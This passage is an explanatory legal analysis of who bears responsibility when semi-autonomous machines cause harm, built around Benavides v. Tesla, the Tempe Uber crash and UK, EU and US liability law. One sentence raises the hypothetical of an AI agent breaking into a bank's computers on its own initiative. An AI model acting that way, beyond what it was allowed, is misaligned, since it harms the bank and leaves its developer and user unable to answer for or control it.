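A court divides responsibility by deciding legal claims. The person suing (the claimant or plaintiff) chooses which claims to bring, and each claim determines what she must prove and whom she can sue. A manufacturer can therefore be liable under one claim but not another for the same wrong decision by a machine. The state can also prosecute.

### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in that position would have taken, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. She need only show that each is more likely than not. She can sue anyone who owed her the duty, whether an engineer's employer, the operator or the company that deployed the machine.

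The American judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test of reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose when nobody was aboard. Under his test, a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the software in the benefits case produces 100 false matches a year, and a second reviewer would cut the chance that each one stops a payment from 0.5 to 0.1, preventing 40 wrongful stoppages. If each stoppage costs a claimant £1,500, the reviewer prevents £60,000 of losses for a salary of £40,000, and dropping the post was careless (leaving aside the special rules for suing public bodies). If each costs £800, the reviewer prevents only £32,000 of losses and the office passes the test. Courts rarely do this sum literally, but it is a useful check on an organisation that says a precaution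 was too expensive.

The main obstacle for someone harmed by software is getting evidence. She has to show what the company's engineers knew and which tests they skipped, and the company holds the records.

### Product defect

A claim for a defective product is about the product, not how carefully its maker behaved. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design, such as a cracked brake disc. A design defect affects every item made to that design. A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. Copies of a program are normally identical, so software disputes usually concern design or warnings.

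*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida courts use for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under either test, a Florida statute requires the jury to judge the design by what engineers knew when the company made the product, not at the time of the accident.

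Lawyers call this strict liability because the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. In practice the risk-utility test comes close to negligence, since a jury that decides a company should have chosen a safer design has nearly decided that it was careless. Claimants can sue manufacturers and, in many places, sellers under this claim, but not operators. American courts have disagreed about whether software sold on its own is a product.

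### Strict liability without a defect

Some rules make a party pay even if the product had no defect. German law, for example, makes a car's keeper liable, up to a cap, for injuries that arise from the car's operation, even if nobody drove badly. The injured person only has to prove that this operation caused her injury.

A strict liability rule suits the case of the clashing staff numbers, in which nobody was to blame. But a legislature usually has to create it beforehand, because courts are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities.

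### Criminal fault

A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. Depending on the offence, that state of mind may be intention, recklessness or gross negligence, which is a very serious failure of care. A program cannot have a guilty state of mind, so the prosecutor has to prove that a person or an organisation had one.

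The problem of many hands often makes it easier to prosecute the operator than the company. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, prosecutors in England charged the ferry company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990 because they could not show that anyone senior enough to represent the company was personally guilty. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a British jury can now convict an organisation without finding any one director personally guilty, if a gross breach of its duty of care caused a death and the way its senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of that breach. This makes it more realistic to prosecute a company that gave its operators an impossible job.

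### Comparative fault and unpaid shares

Under the rule of comparative fault, a court divides damages among the parties by their percentage of fault. Suppose a pedestrian loses £100,000 in a crash, and the court finds her 10 per cent at fault, the driver 60 per cent and the manufacturer 30 per cent. She bears £10,000 of the loss.

How she collects the rest depends on a second rule. If liability is several, each party owes only its own share, so the driver owes £60,000 and the manufacturer £30,000. If the driver has no money, the victim gets only £30,000. If liability is joint, she can collect the whole £90,000 from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover £60,000 from the driver. The rule therefore determines whether the victim or the other wrongdoer bears the loss when one wrongdoer can't pay. With semi-autonomous machines, the operator is often an individual with modest savings and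 the manufacturer a large company, so manufacturers prefer several liability. Joint liability seems fairer when the victim did nothing wrong, since the manufacturer contributed to the harm.

Courts also differ in how they treat claimants who were partly at fault. Some American states let a driver who was 67 per cent to blame recover the other 33 per cent of her losses. Most give her nothing, because her share of the blame is above a cut-off of about half. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot killed the driver. The case that Tesla lost was unusual because the victims were bystanders, so the driver's mistakes could not reduce their damages to nothing.

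### The crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping that its driver assistance would help on his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo, in Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the following account, much of it undisputed. On the evening of 25 April 2019, McGee was driving along Card Sound Road, a dimly lit, two-lane rural road, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver supervises. It limited the car to 45 miles per hour on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 while Autopilot continued to steer.

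The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic brakes.

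Tesla's systems had logged 23 "strikeouts" against McGee for inattentive driving in three months. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. On the last drive he already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have given him another. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on Card Sound Road.

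McGee settled with the victims separately, which left Tesla as the only defendant. According to Midpage (2025), a legal research service, the judge dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial. The jury considered the remaining claims of defective design and failure to warn.

### The arguments about design and cause

The plaintiffs said that the car lacked three features it should have had:

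- Geofencing, which would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.
- A camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Tesla's system relied on detecting hands on the wheel.
- Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

They also argued that the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. McGee's testimony gave them some support. "I trusted the technology too much," he said (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). He had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it.

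In a motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes on the floor, and he admitted that paying attention to the road was his job. Tesla said that it had tested the best-rated 2019 cars with driver assistance and that none could have avoided the collision.

Tesla's argument that no car could have stopped in time is a good answer to the claim about braking. Florida law judges a 2019 car by what was possible in 2019, and a car that braked for everything beside the road would often brake unnecessarily, which could cause rear-end collisions. The argument is a weaker answer to the claims about geofencing and better monitoring, which work long before a car has to stop. It would help Tesla to show that no reasonable manufacturer would have added them, and the company did argue that neither was customary.

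The plaintiffs had trouble proving causation for those two features. Their experts conceded that geofencing would not have prevented McGee from accelerating. One of them, Mary Cummings, also conceded that she could not know whether he would have left his phone alone if he had been steering. Drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. Still, a driver who looks away from the road while steering by hand soon notices the car drifting, and a jury could reasonably infer that McGee took longer to look up because the car kept to its lane. Cummings thought he had assumed that the car would compensate for his inattention.

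On warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive while looking for a phone, and that McGee had never read the manual. Under Florida precedent, an inadequate warning cannot have caused the harm if the person did not read it. That defeats the complaint about the manual, but the complaint about the dashboard alerts is harder to dismiss. Tesla said the car gave McGee one audible and four visual alerts in the 75 seconds before the crash. The court's pretrial order recorded a message 66 seconds before the crash that the cruise control would not brake, and no further alert until Autopilot shut down. If both accounts are right, nearly all the warnings came at the start of that period, leaving about a minute without alerts in which McGee could drop his phone and look for it.

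The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supporting Tesla on appeal, argued that such verdicts could discourage manufacturers from offering features that save lives. It reasoned that Tesla could have escaped liability by leaving Autopilot out, because the plaintiffs claimed only that cars with Autopilot need geofencing and a driver camera. The worry is reasonable, but the argument rests on the assumption that Autopilot only adds safety. Federal regulators found that Autopilot inspired confidence while doing too little to keep drivers attentive. If a feature makes drivers less careful, it is fair to expect its maker to deal with the added risk.

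### The missing crash data

The jury also heard how hard it had been to get the car's data on the crash. Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", which included what its cameras had detected, and marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that about two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 their lawyers recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker, who found the data within minutes on a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents. The data included confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

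Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied that anyone had hidden it. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it.

Both sides used the recovered data, which showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 170 feet in under two seconds. An alarm at that point would have given McGee little chance to look up and stop, though immediate automatic braking could have slowed the car a great deal. If McGee had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds away. The data supports Tesla's point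 that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash, and also the plaintiffs' point that the car had detected people in its path and given no warning.

Tesla argued that the jury should never have heard about the data dispute. The plaintiffs had presented it as a reason for punitive damages. After the jury had heard the evidence, Bloom ruled it irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. This looks like one of Tesla's better objections, because a company's handling of data after a crash is weak evidence about whether its design was defective and is likely to anger jurors.

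### The verdict

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, a summary by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, gives the compensatory damages as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, or $129 million in all. Tesla owes 33 per cent of that, or $42.57 million, and does not have to cover McGee's share of $86.43 million.

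The jury then awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so Tesla owes $242.57 million. The jury's awards come to $329 million, and Tesla's part is about 74 per cent. A company that was one-third responsible for the crash thus bears nearly three-quarters of the money. The two figures are consistent because they measure different things. The 33 per cent divides the victims' losses between two parties, while the punitive award depends on how badly Tesla behaved and how much it would take to punish a company of its size. (Hanson Bridgett notes that Tesla was worth about $1 trillion. The award is 0.02 per cent of that, not the 0.0002 per cent that the firm gives.)

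The jury did not use a formula to reach the 33 per cent. If the defect and McGee's inattention were both but-for causes, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley value assigns each a half. The jury evidently thought McGee's conduct was worse, but jurors give no reasons, so nobody can check how much worse they thought it was, or why.

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. After the verdict, it filed a motion for judgment in its favour, a new trial or smaller damages, pointing out that the jury had awarded Angulo $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million. Bloom denied the motion in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she concluded that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

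### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). In July 2026 the appeal was in written briefing, and business groups filed several briefs supporting Tesla.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, focused on the punitive damages. The trial was only about strict liability, so the plaintiffs could establish a defect without proving that Tesla was at fault. But punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and the state's courts have compared the necessary fault to manslaughter. The Foundation worries that jurors will punish a company merely because its product was defective. That danger is real, but the judge told jurors they could award punitive damages only if they found intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

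Tesla's strongest precedent is *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court refused in 2025 to allow a claim for punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. The court relied on evidence that Autopilot was state of the art, that it met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers. Federal courts normally have to follow such rulings when they apply state law. The plaintiffs can answer that Tesla had recorded McGee's misuse 23 times and kept letting him use Autopilot again. Even so, the punitive award looks more vulnerable than the defect finding, because evidence that a company could have done more about a known risk falls well short of showing a state of mind close to that required for manslaughter.

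Tesla also disputes how the trial court applied Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times the compensatory damages. The court calculated the cap from the full $129 million, which would permit $387 million. Tesla calculates it from its own share of $42.57 million. The Chamber of Commerce supports Tesla's reading, arguing that under the court's reading a defendant who was 1 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla adds that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits the punitive damages to an amount equal to its compensatory share.

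| If the appeals court upholds liability and | Punitive damages | Tesla owes in total | Tesla's part of all damages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| leaves the award alone | $200m | $242.57m | 74% |
| applies the cap to Tesla's share | $127.71m | $170.28m | 66% |
| limits punishment to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $85.14m | 50% |
| removes punitive damages | $0 | $42.57m | 33% |

The court could also order a new trial or find that Tesla owes nothing. Seven years after the crash, the victims' lawyers were still defending the verdict on who was liable. Some legislatures have tried to settle that question before anyone is hurt.

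### Britain's advance allocation

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act requires safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. A company that gives false safety information, or withholds relevant information, may be committing a crime.

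The person in the driving seat becomes the "user in charge". While the car drives itself, she cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. She still has other duties, such as having insurance. If the car signals her to take over, it must allow her enough time to do so, and her immunity ends when that time runs out.

A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim doesn't need to prove a defect or obtain the software's records, because that is left to the insurer.

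This is a clear improvement for victims of fully automated driving, but it would not have helped McGee. His car needed constant supervision, so it could not have qualified, and the law would have treated him as an ordinary driver. The 2024 Act does address one of the plaintiffs' complaints by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Otherwise, the old rules still apply to cars that share the driving with a supervising human, although responsibility is hardest to divide for these cars. The British government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

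### The European Union's product rules

The EU has rewritten its rules on defective products instead of creating a new responsible party. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers a car sold in 2025, even if the car crashes in 2028.

The new directive counts software as a product, whether a company sells it alone, inside a machine or as an online service. It exempts free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A court judging whether a product is defective can consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer cannot escape liability for a defect that it introduced later through an update.

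Several rules help claimants who struggle to get evidence. If a claimant makes a plausible case, they can have a court order the company to disclose what it knows. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court makes the same presumption if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective or that a defect likely caused the harm, and the court presumes the rest. The company can rebut each presumption with evidence.

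These rules would have changed *Benavides* considerably. A company that failed to produce a snapshot on its own servers would have faced a presumption of defect, which is more predictable than letting lawyers argue about whether the failure showed a guilty conscience. The directive also forbids courts to reduce a manufacturer's liability because a third party contributed to the harm. If the jury's valuation had stood, Tesla would have owed the victims all $129 million and could then have sought McGee's share from him. That is three times Tesla's share of compensatory damages in Florida, but only about half of its total there including punitive damages, which the directive does not provide for.

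The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, so the woman who lost nine weeks of rent money could not use it. By default, a manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Victims therefore still bear the losses from some of the unforeseeable errors that worried Matthias.

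The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of the first gap. It concerned claims based on fault, including those against organisations that use AI. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did so. Claims against organisations that use AI therefore still depend largely on each country's law.

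The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by their level of risk, creates duties that could help victims prove fault, though it gives them no general right to damages. The makers of high-risk systems must design them to log events automatically and to let people understand, supervise and override them. Organisations that use the systems must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must normally keep the logs for at least six months. High-risk systems include software that decides who qualifies for public benefits. If an office gave a caseworker four minutes per file and no payroll record, that would be good evidence that it had broken its duty.

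These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, EU legislators agreed an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on that list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### The American dispute of autumn 2026

The United States has no comparable federal law, and the Trump administration has argued that the country doesn't need one. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, think existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". In October a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair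 any harm.

A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent dangers that no regulator has thought of, which gives lawsuits an advantage over detailed rules. But lawsuits deter companies only if claimants can win. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main federal law against hacking, for instance, requires proof of intent. If an agent breaks into a bank's computers on its own initiative, its developer and its user may both have lacked that intent. It is also unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it should be liable.

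Weil's objection is strongest for crimes and for claims that depend on intent. A bank could still sue a careless developer for negligence, which requires no intent, but it would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and show which precaution was missing. If everyone took reasonable care, the bank could not recover for negligence. *Benavides* also shows how long lawsuits take to resolve liability, even when the machine was an ordinary consumer product and the victims had determined lawyers.

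Two proposals in Congress would change what claimants have to prove. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack. This resembles negligence, because developers that set such limits would have a defence. The bill places the duty on developers, but only for hacking. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has published a draft that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

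Trahan's draft would do more for victims of errors that nobody could have prevented, and victims would not have to argue over what counts as reasonable. But a developer is not always best placed to prevent the harm. In the PocketOS case, the hosting company could have delayed the deletion and the customer could have stored its token elsewhere. A law that makes the developer pay first would work better if the developer could then recover part of the cost from a careless user or supplier, as a British insurer can.

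## Testing the models on crash and accident investigations

The *Benavides* jury had to divide responsibility for a crash between two parties. Accident investigators study similar crashes without apportioning responsibility. They can criticise people or organisations that nobody has sued, such as a regulator, and they usually get the machine's data early, with its maker's help. Their reports are among the fullest public records of how semi-autonomous machines go wrong, so they are a good test of the causal formulas, provided readers do not treat them as findings of blame.

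### What safety investigators decide

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates major transport accidents to prevent similar ones. Its staff gather the facts, and its members then adopt findings, a probable cause, contributing factors and recommendations. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) opens by stating that the agency does not assign fault or blame. Federal regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties" that do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities.

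The U.S. Code also bars the use of any part of a Board report as evidence in a civil action for damages over a matter that the report mentions. By its wording, the ban does not cover prosecutions. *§ 835.2 Definitions*, in the federal regulations, applies the ban to reports that contain the Board's determinations, including the probable cause. Investigators' factual reports are a separate category. In a helicopter case that Mondaq summarises, one side argued that it had relied only on facts in a Board report, but the court struck out the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

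Companies have less reason to hold back under this arrangement, because the Board's conclusions can't be used to sue them. The arrangement also gives companies a role in the investigation that other people lack. In the crash described below, the formal parties to the investigation were Volvo, Uber and Arizona's transport department. The operator was not a party, although the probable cause was about her. Someone assigning responsibility can learn a great deal from such a report about what happened and what would have prevented it, but "probable cause" does not mean "most to blame".

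### The Tempe crash

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was approaching at about 45 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. The NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

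| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, with similar predictions | Looking down |
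| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back emergency braking for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Steers left at 39 mph |

The software never correctly predicted that Herzberg would cross. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement. Its engineers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although other people at Uber knew that pedestrians did this. The company trained its operators to expect this, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

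The braking design made matters worse. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so if avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than set limits, the system waited one second without alerting the operator. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. If the system could then avoid the collision within those limits, it braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make an impact less severe. Uber relied on Vasquez to handle emergencies, but its system alerted her to this one a fifth of a second before impact.

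Volvo had built the car with its own automatic braking for pedestrians, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems were incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had solved both problems and left Volvo's braking on.

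While the car was moving, Vasquez spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. This estimate is cautious because it deducts the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. A car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would have covered in the same time without braking, so an attentive driver could have started braking about a second later than this estimate implies.

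*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. It would be unreasonable if the alert had been her only warning, but her job was to watch the road, and if she had done so she would not have needed to respond instantly.

Much of the investigation concerned why Vasquez wasn't watching. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable, which researchers call automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the video. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Fortune (2019) reports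 that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Uber's testing division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

Arizona let companies test automated cars on public roads without reviewing their safety plans, as long as someone was in the car. The state had not changed its rules when the report came out 20 months later.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Yet all six recommendations went to organisations: two to Arizona, two to the federal road-safety regulator, one to an association of state officials and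 one to Uber. The probable cause is the failure closest to the collision, but the recommendations better show where the Board thought change would prevent another death.

Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, wrote separately that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". Blaming someone for an error they did not predict requires this kind of foresight. Anyone could have foreseen that a distracted operator would miss a pedestrian whom the software had misjudged, even though nobody at Uber could have known that Herzberg would cross that road that night.

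### The prosecution of the operator

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Yavapai's chief prosecutor wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons in her letter, which she sent eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. She recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

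Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only".

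Her lawyers also disputed the NTSB's conclusion that she was looking at her personal phone. They said that phone was on the passenger seat playing the television programme, while she read a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to choose between these accounts. If she was reading messages from work, she would be less to blame, and Uber would have had another reason to examine how it used its operators' attention.

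The case against Vasquez was strong on either account. She knew the rule, she could have watched the road, and watching it would probably have saved Herzberg's life. She had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" implies. Prosecuting only her is harder to justify, since Uber's managers also knew about the danger and had more ways to reduce it. Polk may have had good reasons for not charging the company, such as the difficulty of proving its state of mind, but no one can check them from her letter.

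### Applying the scores to Tempe

To apply Chockler and Halpern's formula, an investigator needs to know what would have happened if each party had acted properly. The NTSB report provides unusually good evidence on this.

| Failure | Would acting properly have prevented the collision? | Degree of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber's software could not predict Herzberg's path | Yes, according to Uber's simulation of a later version | 1 |
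| Uber switched off Volvo's braking | Yes, in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations | 1 in those 17 |
| Vasquez did not watch the road | Very likely | 1 |
| Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk | Yes | 1 |
| Uber removed the second employee and rarely checked operators | Possibly | 1 if so |
| Arizona did not review Uber's plans | Possibly, if a review would have changed them | 1 if so |

The scores are consistent with the report's finding that none of these failures was enough by itself, but they give no reason to single out one as the probable cause and call the others contributing factors. The same will often be true of accidents in systems with several independent safeguards. If any one safeguard could have prevented the harm, the harm occurs only when all of them fail, and each failure scores 1. In the variant of the benefits case where both checks had to work to prevent the harm, each failed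 check scored only 1/2. The formula is therefore less useful for ranking the people who let safeguards fail when an organisation has better backups.

Assigning shares of responsibility doesn't resolve the problem. If the investigator uses only the first four failures, each gets a Shapley value of a quarter, so Uber's two failures add up to half. If she treats Uber as a single party that could have acted properly or not, then Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg get a third each. The facts are the same in both calculations, but the shares depend on whether she counts failures or parties, and the arithmetic doesn't settle which is right. She also has to decide whether a share assigned to Herzberg, who was killed, should reduce anyone else's, which is a legal and moral question.

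Mu and Najib's version can use the evidence about chance. Suppose the software had failed and Herzberg was crossing, and consider only Vasquez's attention and Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's braking. If the 20 simulations are equally likely, Volvo's system would have failed to avoid Herzberg 15 per cent of the time. The NTSB gives no figure for an attentive driver. If Vasquez, paying attention, would have failed 20 per cent of the time, independently of the braking system, Uber's degree of responsibility is 0.51 and hers is 0.46. At 10 per cent, Uber's is 0.47 and hers is 0.52. The ranking therefore depends on a number that nobody measured, and an investigator who published either pair of figures would give a false impression of precision.

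The formula is more informative about Uber's decision to remove the second employee. Suppose two attentive people are in the car and either could prevent a crash. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for keeping pedestrians safe, because the other could make up for a lapse. With only one person, the degree rises to 1. Uber thus made safety depend far more on Vasquez's attention without improving her ability to pay attention. Its managers could have calculated this before the change, and the result would have been a good reason to start checking the cameras.

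Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also distinguishes the company from the operator. Vasquez took a risk with one car, while Uber's managers chose how to staff and monitor a fleet of 40 in Tempe and had already caught operators using phones. The managers' estimate of the chance that at least one operator would miss a pedestrian should have been much higher than Vasquez's estimate for a single trip.

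Douer and Meyer's single-decision measure of influence would give Vasquez a low score because she wasn't looking at the road. That score is misleading, as it would be for a caseworker who chose not to open the payroll record.

None of the formulas represents very well how Uber's weak oversight relates to the operator's distraction. The weak oversight made the distraction more likely, and the NTSB found that the company's safety culture had contributed to it specifically. A model can include an arrow from one failure to the other, but that arrow doesn't determine how far a person who gives in to a predictable temptation may blame the employer who left her exposed to it. The NTSB didn't try to answer that question, and a court would have to.

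### Hands-free driving and two more fatal crashes

The Tempe crash involved a trained employee in a test car. In March 2026, the NTSB adopted findings on two crashes in which ordinary customers were driving, published in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both happened at night in early 2024 and involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles per hour hit a stationary car and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, another hit two stationary cars at 72 miles per hour in a work zone with a limit of 45, killing both of their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked.

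The Board again named the drivers first among the causes. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and relied too much on the system. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The Board also listed Ford's technology among the contributing factors in both crashes. In San Antonio, the system could not detect and respond to the stationary car, and in Philadelphia, its design permitted excessive speed in a work zone.

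Ford monitored drivers with a camera, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction warning, so a driver could look away repeatedly without setting it off. The camera also couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. Ford designed this safeguard specifically to deal with inattention, so the company can't reasonably treat the inattention as unforeseeable. The NTSB had been reporting on drivers' overreliance on automation since at least 2017.

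That doesn't excuse the Philadelphia driver, who made several dangerous choices that had nothing to do with BlueCruise. Newsday reported that prosecutors had charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and that the case was still pending. Such a charge doesn't mean that Ford's design didn't matter.

Sometimes the data does clear the software. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) describes a Tesla that ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB reported a month later that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. An investigator who relied on the driver's account would have looked for a fault in the wrong place. The override is strong evidence that the software didn't cause the car's speed, though *Benavides*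 shows that a manufacturer can still share responsibility when the driver pressed the accelerator.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

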